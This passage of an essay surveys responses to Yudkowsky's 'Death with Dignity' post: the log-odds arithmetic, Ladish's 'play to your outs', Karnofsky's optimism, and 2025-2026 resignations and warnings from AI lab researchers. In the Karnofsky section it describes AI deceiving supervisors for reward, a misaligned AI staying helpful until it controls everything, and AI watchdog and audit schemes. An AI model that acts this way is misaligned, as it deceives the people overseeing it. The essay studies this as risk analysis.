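In log odds, a 1% chance is −6.63 bits and a 0.1% chance is −9.96 bits. Their average is −8.30, equivalent to a flat chance of about 0.32%. The safe option scores −7.64, so a person who maximizes expected log odds chooses it and gives up 50 worlds.

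The score also depends on when the person looks at the coin, even though humanity's situation is the same either way. Before anyone looks, the chance of survival is 0.55%, which scores −7.50 bits, better than the safe option. Someone who plans to look before calculating the score expects −8.30 bits, so they prefer the safe option.

So this person has a reason not to find out how the coin landed. Having chosen the toss, they expect to lose 0.8 bits by learning the result, even if the information is free and they could ignore it. To avoid learning it, they would accept a relative cut of up to about 42% in humanity's chance of survival, as long as the chance stayed above 0.32%. This is an awkward result for a unit of dignity, because much of the post is about facing unpleasant facts.

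The commenter mistakenly attributed the problem to the logarithm being convex. The logarithm is concave, meaning that its graph bends downward, so spreading out the possible results lowers their average score. Log odds are concave below 50% and convex above it. The conclusion about avoiding information is therefore right for the small chances in the example, but people who think survival is likely would make the opposite mistake. Offered a flat 99.5% chance of survival or an even gamble between 99% and 99.9%, a log-odds maximizer takes the gamble, because the gamble's average log odds correspond to a 99.68% chance. The actual average is 99.45%, so taking the gamble lowers the chance of survival.

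Vaniver, another commenter, suggested that dignity could be a unit of measurement without being the thing to maximize, just as people measure wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally. That would be enough to keep the definition, but it leaves open what a person should do when they face a real gamble.

### The bankroll reply

Yudkowsky answered that playing for log odds makes sense in the short term for the same reason a gambler bets only part of their money. *The Kelly Criterion* works through the standard case, a series of even-money bets on a biased coin. Say the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A gambler who stakes everything on heads each time multiplies their expected wealth by 1.2 per round, which is the highest possible average. But they have a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten rounds, and the high average comes from the rare gambler who wins all ten.

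A gambler who stakes 20% each time typically grows their money by about 2% per round and never goes broke. That fraction gives the highest average logarithm of wealth, so a person who maximizes average log wealth one bet at a time also does well over many bets. Yudkowsky described a bet with a 51% chance of doubling one's money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. Its average return is positive, but someone who expects more chances to bet should refuse it.

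He listed three conditions for treating humanity's chances like this:

- There will be later opportunities to gain log odds.
- There won't be later opportunities that simply add a lump of probability, whatever the position by then.
- The process could go on long enough to reach diminishing returns.

In a later comment, he said more simply that people should aim to raise the absolute probability of survival in the long term but can pursue dignity in the short term, at least until humanity's chances are no longer so low. A reader replied that this ought to be in the post. It probably should have been, because it makes log odds a rule of thumb rather than an ultimate goal.

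The third condition matters more than it may seem. A participant in the discussion of *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* pointed out that Kelly betting maximizes the long-run growth rate of anyone's wealth, though it maximizes expected utility only for people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. But humanity either survives or doesn't, and it gets only one try. Pursuing log odds in the short term therefore makes sense only if it leads to a higher chance of survival in the end.

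Whether they do depends on how much progress comes later. If later work adds two bits whichever option people choose, the safe option ends at 1.97%, while the coin toss ends at 3.88% or 0.40%, for an average of 2.14%, so the coin toss is still better. If later work adds seven bits, the safe option ends at 39.1% and the coin toss averages only 33.9%, because its lucky branch has reached the part of the curve where each extra bit adds less probability. The two options are equal at about 4.9 bits, and below that a person who maximizes log odds makes the wrong choice.

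In the post, Yudkowsky expects a handful of projects to add a few bits, followed by more bad news and then extinction. On that forecast humanity never gets near 4.9 bits of net progress, so the bankroll argument gives no reason to refuse the coin toss. He also distrusts gambles because he thinks desperate schemes are usually much worse than they look. He may well be right, but that is a reason to estimate the probabilities properly, whether or not they are measured in log odds.

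The reply can still hold if there is a small chance of much greater progress. Suppose later work will probably add two bits but has a 5% chance of adding seven. The safe option then gives a 3.8% overall chance of survival, and the coin toss gives 3.7%. The safe option comes out ahead because the choice affects the chance of survival much more in the unlikely case.

The original objector's rejoinder applies here: someone who expects to keep gaining log odds should raise their estimate now. Under conservation of expected evidence, today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. A forecaster can't say 1% on Monday while being sure that she will say 2% on Friday. In the rescued example, a person who takes the safe option and says humanity has a 0.5% chance is leaving out the later work they are counting on, and should say 3.8% instead.

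This means that the bits need a baseline, though it doesn't refute the reply. A project earns a bit if it makes the odds twice what they would have been without it, which is how the post uses "counterfactual". If an honest forecaster expected the project all along, her overall estimate won't change when it succeeds. She should even expect her log odds to fall on average as she learns more, as they do when someone looks at the coin. A researcher who judges herself by the running total will usually be disappointed, even if everything she does helps.

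The objector had already accepted the more modest version of the idea. Programmers who train an AI to finish a video game often reward it for clearing levels or collecting keys, even though they care only whether it finishes, because it learns very little from a reward it almost never gets. They still have to check that the AI hasn't settled for collecting keys. Bits of dignity can similarly reward a discouraged person for partial progress, with a similar risk.

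### When the estimate itself is uncertain

So far each situation has had a known chance of survival, but nobody knows humanity's position on the curve. A researcher might be 90% confident that alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, which would make the chance 0.1%, and 10% confident that it is much easier, which would make the chance 30%. Her overall estimate would be 3.09%.

Now she finishes a project that adds one bit in either world. The chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2% in the grim world and from 30% to 46.2% in the hopeful one. Weighted by her confidence in each world, the gains are 0.09 and 1.6 percentage points. The total is about 1.7 points, and about 95% of it comes from the hopeful world, which she thinks is unlikely.

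If all her projects worked equally well in both worlds, this would not change what she does. But suppose she has to choose between a project that adds a bit only if alignment is very hard and one that adds a bit only if it is fairly easy. The first is worth 0.9 expected bits and the second 0.1, so if she is maximizing expected bits, she should prepare for the world where alignment is very hard. But the second project adds 18 times as much to the probability of survival. A commenter noticed this conflict and wondered whether the log-odds goal was really a way to justify working on alignment when the chance of success is close to zero.

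Since Yudkowsky's long-term goal is absolute probability, she should choose the second project. She still gives the hopeful world 10%, expects to fail, and would switch projects if new evidence made that world much less likely. Yudkowsky condemns the reasoning in which people assume whatever their plan needs on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise. Someone who has slipped into this wishful thinking makes the same choice as she does, but then starts to plan, talk and read the news as if alignment were fairly easy.

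The distinction is real, though it may be hard to maintain for ten years. The arithmetic doesn't help much, because the hopeful world decides the choice between these two projects as long as she gives it a probability above about 0.6%. Almost anyone can think of a story that seems at least 1% likely, and nobody can measure whether the right number is 1% or 0.01%. One reader had the same worry in a discussion of *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on why it can be right to choose an option that will probably fail. In a real emergency, the reader might save one person for certain rather than take a 1% chance of saving 1,000, because the 1% estimate could so easily be wrong.

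A project is also worth less if it relies on a more specific hope. Her 10% might consist of five different ways for alignment to turn out easier, each with a 2% chance. A project that helps in only one of them is worth about 0.3 percentage points, compared with the full 1.6 for one that helps in all five. The narrow project is still worth more than preparing for the grim world, but much less than anything broadly useful, such as a trained team that can test whichever approach starts to look promising.

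This is close to what Yudkowsky recommends when he tells people to prepare for a miracle without betting on a particular one. His advice mostly concerns worlds where he is wrong about something important, because only there could preparation save anybody. A simple count of expected bits would give those worlds very little weight, because he thinks they are improbable. Where the two conflict, the advice about miracles is the better guide.

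## How colleagues and readers answered

The 2022 post drew hundreds of comments and several essays in reply, and their writers objected to different parts of it. Cleo Nardo's *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* offers a useful way to compare them. Nardo imagines someone who cares deeply about humanity's survival but thinks nothing they do has a decent chance of securing it. Such people often do nothing to help, even when some option still would. They may lie in bed depressed or spend a big technology salary on pleasures.

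Nardo sees three ways to avoid this. People can change their psychology so that long odds no longer stop them from working, change their beliefs so that the odds look better, or change their goal. Nardo prefers the first for anyone who can manage it, but thinks history shows that this is really hard. Yudkowsky changed the goal from survival to small gains in the log odds of survival. Many who answered him wanted to keep the original goal.

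### Objections to the word "dignity"

A commenter using the name AI_WAIFU rejected the new goal. They wrote that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". They doubted that they would fight as hard for dignity as for a future they actually wanted, and they expected the post to push people into "ineffective doomerism". They planned to think carefully, put on some anime soundtracks and get to work. If humanity survived, they wanted to be able to look back and see that they had met the challenge.

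Vaniver defended the post with a story about a person who decides early in life to build a time machine, because success would be worth so much. Evidence against time travel piles up, but the person thinks the stakes are too high to accept it, so their plans get crazier. With a smaller ambition, such as building a flying car, they could plan for the world as it is.

The story is a fair warning about ambitions that no evidence can change. But building a time machine takes different work from building a flying car, whereas most of what adds dignity is also what someone trying to win would do. Research on reading an AI's intentions, for example, serves both goals. If the work is mostly the same, choosing between dignity and winning matters mostly for people's mood and for how they handle gambles.

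One of Yudkowsky's co-workers liked both the post and AI_WAIFU's refusal. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing touch with reality, and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation. He advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. This advice is sensible but limited, because people can tell whether an attitude gets them working much more easily than whether it leads them to good plans.

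Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but objects to its name. When Ladish searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. The phrase made him picture someone peaceful who had stopped fighting, and he found that depressing.

His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where "outs" are the unlikely draws that would still let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards from the forty left in her deck, a 5% chance. Limiting her losses in the other 95% of cases is pointless, so she should play now to make sure that either card wins the game if she draws it.

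Yudkowsky had told readers not to set their hearts on survival, but Ladish says imagining a wonderful future helps him get up in the morning. Borrowing an image from Soares, he also says he has "detached" his grim-o-meter, meaning that his mood no longer follows how bad things are. He thinks a good player can know she will probably lose and still look for a way to win. In Nardo's terms, he keeps the goal and the beliefs and tries to change the psychology.

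He also anticipates the charge that he is telling people to plan on comfortable improbabilities. He argues that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that it's legitimate to work on one of them while doubting that the others will come together in time. The distinction is a good one. The researcher with three 20% assumptions went wrong because her plan needed all three to hold, while humanity could survive even if they didn't. But people with a plan often decide too quickly that everyone's survival depends on it.

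### Whether anyone knows their outs

Joe Collman, a commenter, thought the comparison to the card game Magic misleads people because Magic players know their outs and people facing AI don't. He warned that people may treat something as an out when it isn't one, or may assume that the outs they can think of are a large share of the total. In the second case, they can wreck chances they never noticed while feeling that they are playing well. Collman suggested that anyone adopting the frame first imagine someone screaming at them that they will never know all their outs.

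Another commenter noted that one possible out is that the next few turns will be less devastating than they look, in which case ordinary sound play beats almost any gamble. The commenter saw no reason to keep talking about outs if the advice is just to learn more about the game.

Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but didn't think it was any harder than adding dignity. He said he knew of no outs at the time, but he was working on things that an out might require and hoping that someone would come up with a good one. That is very close to what Yudkowsky meant by preparing for a miracle, which supports Ladish's view that the two strategies are the same.

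One commenter argued that "dignity" might still be the better word because people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified, even when each plan alone seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%. The commenter compared this to tidying a program when nobody knows where the bugs are. The commenter would have preferred Ladish's version if people had outs and knew how to play to them. Whether they do may be the main disagreement between the two camps, and Ladish's admission that he knew of no outs counts somewhat against him.

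### Rash plans and cross-purposes

Several readers worried that the new slogan, "play to your outs", would encourage reckless acts. In a card game, any win is better than any loss, so a losing player should sacrifice anything for a chance to win, but that isn't true in life. One commenter compared a drastic action that improves humanity's chances by 2% with one that improves them by 0.02%. The first might be worth a lot of pain and the second might not, but someone following the slogan would take either if it were the best out available.

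Ladish had written that most crazy or violent plans are dumb and unlikely to work. The same commenter replied that when every plan has only a tiny chance of working, the relevant test is whether the plans with the highest chances are violent, which could be true even if most violent plans are useless.

Ladish thought it was enough to refer readers to Yudkowsky's warnings. He was frustrated that people expected more, and compared their request to asking someone who writes about standing up to bullies to add that readers shouldn't murder anyone. Collman answered that it's much easier to do huge damage than to solve the problem, so a frame that inspires many good plans could still do net harm if it convinces a few people that they need dangerous ones. Ladish accepted the concern but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo,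 the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, though the attack still killed more than a dozen people.

Yudkowsky's post argued at length against desperate schemes but still drew some in the comments, which suggests that changing the slogan doesn't make much difference here. One reader wrote that "a cornered rat should always fight" and wanted people to break moral rules for even a tiny improvement in the odds. The reader also proposed getting more out of researchers by giving them drugs and wiring electrodes to the pleasure centres of their brains. Yudkowsky told the reader to step back and not to injure the reputations of people who were watching for a real opportunity.

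One commenter objected that Ladish's advice doesn't scale, and expected a hundred people following it without shared leadership to do "a bunch of random stuff", often at cross-purposes. For example, one person's out might depend on the most careful company staying ahead, while another's depends on a treaty that stops every company. Each could spend years undoing the other's work. The commenter also suspected that readers liked the essay because it was less uncomfortable than Yudkowsky's, and that it gave them only the illusion of a strategy.

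Ladish replied that he worried more about people failing to come up with good plans than about people coming up with dangerous ones. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the point about coordination. He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was a counterproductive frame for him, somewhat confident that his own frame suited people like him, and not very confident that it would suit people in general.

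Some readers had good reasons for wanting the grimmer version. One argued that if humanity survives, it will probably be because key people seize an unexpected chance at a critical moment. They would do that better, this reader thought, if they had already come to terms with the danger than if they were panicking for the first time. Another had gone through a period of mourning in 2017 and thought it had been important, but didn't want to spend every working hour in that mood. This reader suggested that people absorb Yudkowsky's warnings first and then work day to day in Ladish's spirit. This seems the most practical proposal in the discussion, because it uses each phrase for what it does well.

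### Karnofsky's case that luck could be enough

Choosing a hopeful belief only because it helps is risky, as Nardo warns. Holden Karnofsky was more hopeful because he thought the evidence didn't support Yudkowsky's forecast, which is a better reason.

Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. In early 2023 he described a "minimal-dignity" future in which the groups working on existential risk hardly grow and make no highly surprising discoveries. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%. He argued that a takeover is a fairly specific event, so anyone who thinks it nearly certain has to show why luck couldn't prevent it.

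His story begins with AI systems at roughly human level. He thought aligning these could plausibly be easy or very hard. A system trained on huge amounts of human writing may already have a concept of doing what its supervisor hopes it will do, and a little more training might be enough to make it act on that concept. It would also have a concept of fooling its supervisor, but an AI only about as capable as people may be unable to fool those who carry out basic audits.

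Karnofsky also listed measures that need no breakthrough. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and check a random sample of the arguments in depth so that false alarms aren't rewarded. Companies might test their systems intensively just to avoid lawsuits. They might also find a way to use an AI's internal states to penalize dishonesty during training, at least until systems become clever enough to disguise those states.

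If this works, the next danger is that somebody else builds a more capable or less safe AI. By then, however, safe systems could greatly outnumber unsafe ones, and people could use the safe ones for alignment research, monitoring and computer security. They wouldn't have to keep pace with every advance forever, because a cheap alignment method that everyone adopted could be enough, as could a demonstration of danger clear enough to make governments act.

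Karnofsky named three ways this story could fail:

- AI might go from human level to far beyond it before anyone has safe systems to help.
- Even human-level ability might bring dangerous goals with it.
- Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones.

Karnofsky thought each of the three possibilities was plausible but less than 50% likely. A person could agree with him on every point and still expect catastrophe. If each has a 49% chance of being true and they are independent, humanity has only about a 13% chance of avoiding all three. At 30% each, the chance is about 34%. It would be higher if the three tend to be true or false together, and lower if there are other ways to fail.

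He also relied on his general impression that most successful ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, including some of the efforts that eradicated smallpox. A bed net with gaping holes can still prevent malaria. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers doom from incompetence alone, but it's weaker against Yudkowsky, who thinks that AI differs from malaria because people won't get a second try.

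Karnofsky wrote that humanity isn't stuck at the flat bottom of the logistic success curve, so every improvement helps. He contrasted this with the view that nothing matters except buying time for a miracle and finding brilliant people to produce one. He suspected that the second view partly suits people who would rather do pure research than deal with public relations, regulators and company politics. He said he wasn't emotionally attached to his own view and would probably enjoy working under the other just as much.

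His optimism in 2023 rested partly on the fact that leading models had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little training that rewarded them for results. He guessed that such training would become more common, and it did, as companies came to rely heavily on rewarding models for completing long tasks. This gives an AI more opportunities to learn that deceiving its supervisors can earn rewards.

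In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI "probably pretty close to a 0" on a scale of 0 to 10. Yet he put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people stayed reckless. His 2023 figure was only a lower bound on the odds of avoiding takeover, so comparing the two doesn't show that he had become more hopeful.

In the same conversation, he described a problem for his own scenario. A misaligned AI's best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. The demonstration of danger that might save humanity in the 2023 story would then never happen. People worried about alignment would be in an almost impossible position, he said, because they would have little convincing evidence to show anyone.

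In the 80,000 Hours transcript, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky also estimated how fast AI would improve once it matched human AI researchers. He gave a 50% chance that the next six to twelve months would bring at least as much progress as the previous several years. If they did, safe human-level systems might be able to help for only a few months. He had already taken this possibility into account in 2023, and thought AI systems could do a lot of work in that time.

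Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by then, and he told Wiblin that he wasn't a neutral party because he is married to its president. Believing that the world can muddle through makes it easier to justify working at a company that builds advanced AI. But readers can judge his public arguments without trusting him.

He now has another answer to the problem of motivation, one that doesn't depend on the overall odds. Safety work used to be mostly theory and persuasion, with little feedback. He listed 39 concrete projects and said that people doing most work of this kind can now tell whether they have solved the problem in front of them. He compared this with campaigns that got food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Campaigners had to accept that they were making the situation better without making it good. He and Yudkowsky disagree about the forecast, but both tell people to find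 satisfaction in partial progress.

### Living with the expectation

Other writers largely accepted the forecast and asked how to live with it. By 2023 there were enough of these essays that a compilation, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, sorted them into those about wellbeing and those about determination. It recommended starting with a piece by Ruby Bloom, who helps run LessWrong.

Bloom wrote *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) within two weeks of Yudkowsky's post. He was inclined to agree with Yudkowsky but told readers that there was no consensus and that they should work out their own expectations. He advised them to be gentle with themselves, since it might take months to come to terms with the situation. He also warned against acting rashly or making political moves alone. He noted that even the people with the shortest forecasts were counting in years, so nobody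 had to act that week.

Three years later, in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Bloom called this good advice but not a full answer. He now had a baby daughter and didn't know whether she would reach adolescence. He compared his situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that the illness affected him and everyone he could ever love. He had also hoped technology would let people live for thousands of years, so he felt he had lost much more than an ordinary lifetime.

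His method starts from a rule about which ways of changing a feeling are legitimate. People may change the reality that causes the feeling, make their beliefs more accurate, or remember good things alongside the bad, but they may not adopt a comforting falsehood or fill their attention with distractions. The rule allows a gratitude journal, which adds something good without hiding the danger, but not losing oneself in drugs or addictive games.

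Since the feelings will often remain, Bloom recommends accepting them. He draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to let painful feelings be present while they act on what they value. He says he accepts the feeling but not the situation. In his experience, grief about the future is more likely to fade into the background if he doesn't fight it, and he can enjoy a meal or time with his daughter even while he feels it.

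Bloom's remaining advice is to keep pursuing whatever value is left. He asks whether someone who had lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would burn the last $1,000. He divides effort between "harvesting" value now and "sowing" for later, and thinks people need to do some harvesting to sow well. He says people should sacrifice more of the present when extra work would make a real difference, and that doing so makes less sense when the chances are very low. He keeps working in case one of his assumptions is wrong, and calls this "creating space for miracles".

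Bloom changes his psychology, refuses to change his beliefs for comfort, and adds a goal that he can reach whether or not the world survives. This goal makes his approach sturdier than Ladish's. Someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe has nothing if that fails, but Bloom will have had the years with his family, though he doesn't think this makes up for the loss.

Avoiding comforting beliefs doesn't stop people from holding uncomfortable ones that are also wrong. Bloom recognizes this risk. He feels tempted to raise his estimate of the chance that everyone dies, because certainty is easier to bear than uncertainty and bad news hurts less when he has no hope left to lose. In a comment he put that chance at perhaps 90–95%, and said that emotionally such odds feel like "that's what's happening".

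One reader thought that so much deliberate attention to doom resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder. Bloom had recommended exposure therapy to help people who can't think about anything else learn to face their painful feelings. The reader suggested the reverse exercise of spending a few minutes privately making the best case that the risk is close to zero. That seems a useful check for anyone who refuses on principle to look away from the risk.

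Comparing the two slogans, Bloom also recalled Yudkowsky saying that most people can't work hard on a plan if they instinctively feel it has less than a 70% chance of succeeding. People who expect catastrophe can't honestly feel that confident about survival, but they could about earning one point of dignity. The 70% figure comes from a half-remembered remark and has no data behind it, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people work better towards goals they expect to reach.

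*A Way To Be Okay* tells people that the good future they imagined was never real, and that seeing how little they controlled can help them stop blaming themselves. It concedes that many people need the opposite lesson. A commenter on Bloom's second guide similarly called the lost future a mirage, arguing that extinction had long been the default outcome. Bloom replied that hope had been justified, though not obviously so, when there seemed to be much more time.

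The essays can lead to opposite decisions. *Another Way to Be Okay* recommends small achievable goals and improving one's own corner of the world, and tells readers they may work on something unrelated to AI. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* tells them to feel the blow and then carry on as before, because even a small chance of saving humanity has enormous expected value. Someone with useful skills who is close to collapse could reasonably choose either. Only the second asks readers to change their psychology, so it will help least when they are too distressed to do that.

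A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people could be at peace while working hard against a catastrophe they thought they couldn't prevent, just as many enjoy video games in which the player always dies in the end. The contributor claimed to have reached this state, having stopped wanting the feeling of doom to go away while keeping their plans. But they admitted that they hadn't managed to explain how, beyond an instruction from meditation practice to give up the struggle.

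One commenter there, a parent, doubted that calm is always best. They drew energy from fury at people who put everyone's children at risk, and thought visible anger persuades the public in a way that cool argument doesn't. The contributor answered that they trust angry people less. Another reader, replying to essays of this kind, agreed that letting go was probably the best course but was "still not okay", and envied a spouse who had never heard of any of it. This supports Nardo's warning that changing one's psychology is ideal but hard.

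### A solstice speech about Hal Finney

Some people in these communities hold secular winter solstice gatherings with songs, speeches and a minute of darkness. *Dying Outside, Part 2*, a speech from the winter after Yudkowsky's post, discusses his phrase in relation to the death of Hal Finney, a programmer who developed the paralysing disease ALS. It combines messages by Finney and his friend Max More with remarks by the blogger Scott Alexander.

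By 2013 Finney could move little except his eyes. He wrote that he could still program, perhaps fifty times more slowly than before, and that his life was very satisfying. After he died in 2014, the nonprofit Alcor froze his body in the hope that someone could one day revive him. Prediction markets put the chance of that at 6%. Alexander says that Finney fought hard and "hoped for a miracle, but didn't depend on one".

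Alexander hates the "death with dignity" framing and officially agrees with those who think humanity's chances are fairly good, but he uses the night to consider that he might be wrong. He calls despair a vice of reasoning as well as a moral one. He says a person who learns terrible news should change their beliefs by exactly as much as it warrants, then ask how to live given the new fact. They will still have twenty-four hours to use tomorrow. He ends by adapting a passage C. S. Lewis wrote about the atomic bomb, hoping that if a bomb comes, people will be working, teaching and bathing their children.

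Finney's example shows that someone can face very poor odds without self-deception and still live well, but it may not fully apply to people who expect AI catastrophe. Finney wrote that he was comfortable with his legacy, and he expected his family and his code to outlast him. Bloom complained in 2025 that he couldn't have this comfort because everything he cared about would end at the same time.

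### What readers said the post did to them

Some readers said the post had moved them to act. One, who was already worried by a technical report on alignment, said the post and the report together had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem. They planned to think about it for four days and then probably continue as a hobby, since they lived in Europe and knew of no suitable employers there. A second had also decided not to leave the matter to experts. A third said the thought of dying soon, along with their family and friends, motivated them. They thought looking for a way to prevent catastrophe could be more worthwhile than their well-paid job.

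Others found the post painful. One reader wrote that it had brought them to tears, and guessed that 10–40% of AI researchers were hurt "pretty badly" by such ideas. A climate activist replied that despair had once left members of their movement unable to act. The movement now runs trainings and has task forces to prevent this, and it encourages people to choose work they could keep up for another decade. In the activist's experience, people can have the kind of hope that makes them act without being optimistic.

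The post also changed what some readers believed. One said they now expected whatever future Yudkowsky and MIRI considered most likely, because MIRI's reasoning had seemed very good whenever the reader had checked it. Such deference would increase the number of pessimists in a survey without providing more evidence that they were right. The post convinced another reader, whose ability to take alignment seriously had been "hanging by a thread", that they were looking at a cult.

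A layperson replying to Bloom's first guide felt trapped between these reactions. They couldn't judge the technical arguments, and thought LessWrong's commenters were telling them to quit their job and borrow money for a degree in machine learning. Bloom answered that what a forum seemed to think was not enough reason to take out loans. Another commenter called Yudkowsky a pessimistic outlier who had often been more confident than accurate, and saw little reason to trust him over less gloomy experts such as Christiano.

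These accounts are good evidence that the post could motivate, distress, persuade or repel people, but they don't show which reaction was most common. People who found the post too upsetting may have closed the page without commenting, and those who promised to start alignment research may never have done so. Many of the bleakest comments were predictions about how other people would react. The post also wasn't the only cause of these reactions. Google and OpenAI had announced impressive new systems in the same two weeks, and Bloom attributed the alarm to the post and the announcements together.

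The most worrying report came from Ladish, who had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan will fail. The report is second-hand, it concerns a long-standing habit more than a single post, and Ladish didn't know how large the effect was. But the field had very few leading researchers in 2022, and a lasting loss of motivation in one of them could easily have done more harm than several new hobbyists could make up for.

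## Public statements of alarm and hopelessness in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, most people who wrote about losing hope did so on forums whose readers shared their worries. By late 2026, employees of the leading AI companies were making alarming statements to audiences of millions, and reporters tended to call all of it doom, though the statements differed a good deal. Someone who says disaster will follow unless a company changes course is giving a warning, and probably thinks it could help. Other statements express fear without asking for anything, and a few may express despair. A single statement can combine warning, fear and despair, and people can also hide what they feel.

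### People who don't save for old age

In the summer of 2025, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told The Atlantic that he didn't put money into his retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason, saying he expected machines to be doing all the work by the time he was old, if people were still there. In the resulting profile, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), Matteo Wong described such people as tilting towards "a sort of fatalism".

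An empty retirement account is weak evidence of fatalism, though. Hendrycks wasn't contributing in 2023 either, but he gave a different reason then. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that he wanted quick access to his money if AI led to a war or some other disaster, which suggests he expected to survive it. People can also decide not to save without feeling hopeless. Someone who sees a 60% chance that everyone will be dead before they retire should value a dollar of pension at about 40 cents, and might sensibly spend it now.

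Soares sounds closer to despair. He told Wong that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place, and he compared the companies' safety measures to talking about seat belts while driving towards a cliff. But he had not given up on persuading people to halt AI development. He was spending much more of his effort on raising awareness than on research, and he was about to publish a book calling for a halt.

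A few months later, Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. The resulting article, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, describes them as deeply committed and somewhat relieved. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, and most of the interviewees now expected dangerous systems slightly later than before. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, who in 2022 had urged people to play to their outs. The interviewees' relief suggests that they still thought catastrophe could be avoided. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast "AI 2027", was more pessimistic about politics and thought AI policy was getting worse.

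Wong and Lovely both interviewed prominent people, many of whom run organizations or campaigns. Someone who had given up would find it hard to keep such a job, so both articles are weak evidence of how less prominent researchers felt.

### Two departures in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until 9 February 2026, when he posted his resignation letter on X and warned that "the world is in peril". He wrote that the danger came from AI and also from "a whole series of interconnected crises", quoted in NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), though many commentators suspected that compromises on safety had driven him out. The letter referred to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford, and *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns* mentions his plan to study poetry.

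Sharma's statement is the hardest of these to classify. People in "peril" may still escape, so the word expresses alarm more than despair. He may have left safety research for poetry because he had given up on preventing AI catastrophe, but he may equally have thought that other people could do that work, or that the wider crises needed something besides engineering. He gave no estimate of how likely catastrophe was.

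Hieu Pham left OpenAI the same month, and the explanation given was burnout. Neither that explanation nor Sharma's letter supports the conclusion that the two researchers had lost hope about AI.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He resigned on 8 September 2026, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He didn't think private companies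 should be making this decision alone.

Coxon's post is mainly a warning. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he blamed people for choices they could still make differently and urged other researchers at the labs to reconsider. He also left the industry altogether, but that doesn't necessarily mean he had given up. His job had been to make models more capable, so on his own view of the danger, quitting removed a small contribution to it. An alignment researcher who quit would instead be removing a small contribution to safety.

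Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never answered the essential question of what people are supposed to do, and that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". The complaint is fair for most readers, who can't slow down an AI company. Politicians can try, and some reacted to the post within about two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists a US senator who called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister who wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

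Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger kept his job, and nothing in his reply suggests that he thought the problem was unsolvable.

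Hubinger wrote in his reply that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", but a stranger can't tell from this whether he was distressed or glad that somebody had said it. Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on British television, but Axios also quoted him complaining that such numbers are only gut feeling.

Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If Marks is right, the alarm wasn't limited to junior staff. But this is one insider's impression of his colleagues, and people can be concerned without despairing.

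Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Sharma's letter had reached about a million in its first 48 hours, and a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was due to Coxon's timing, because American opinion had turned against data centres early in 2026 and a large audience was ready to think badly of AI companies. Lichtenberg also suggests there may have been an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so more of them repeat it. This can happen whether or not the claim is true. The view counts therefore reflect the audience and are very weak evidence of the danger or of what researchers feel.

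### Christiano's coin flip

Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the factual claims in Yudkowsky's 2022 post. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures, three evening talks in Toronto, by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover in the next three years. He called this his most important sentence. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes the opening at length. A week later Christiano gave more figures in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

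| Christiano's estimate | Event | Time span | Condition |
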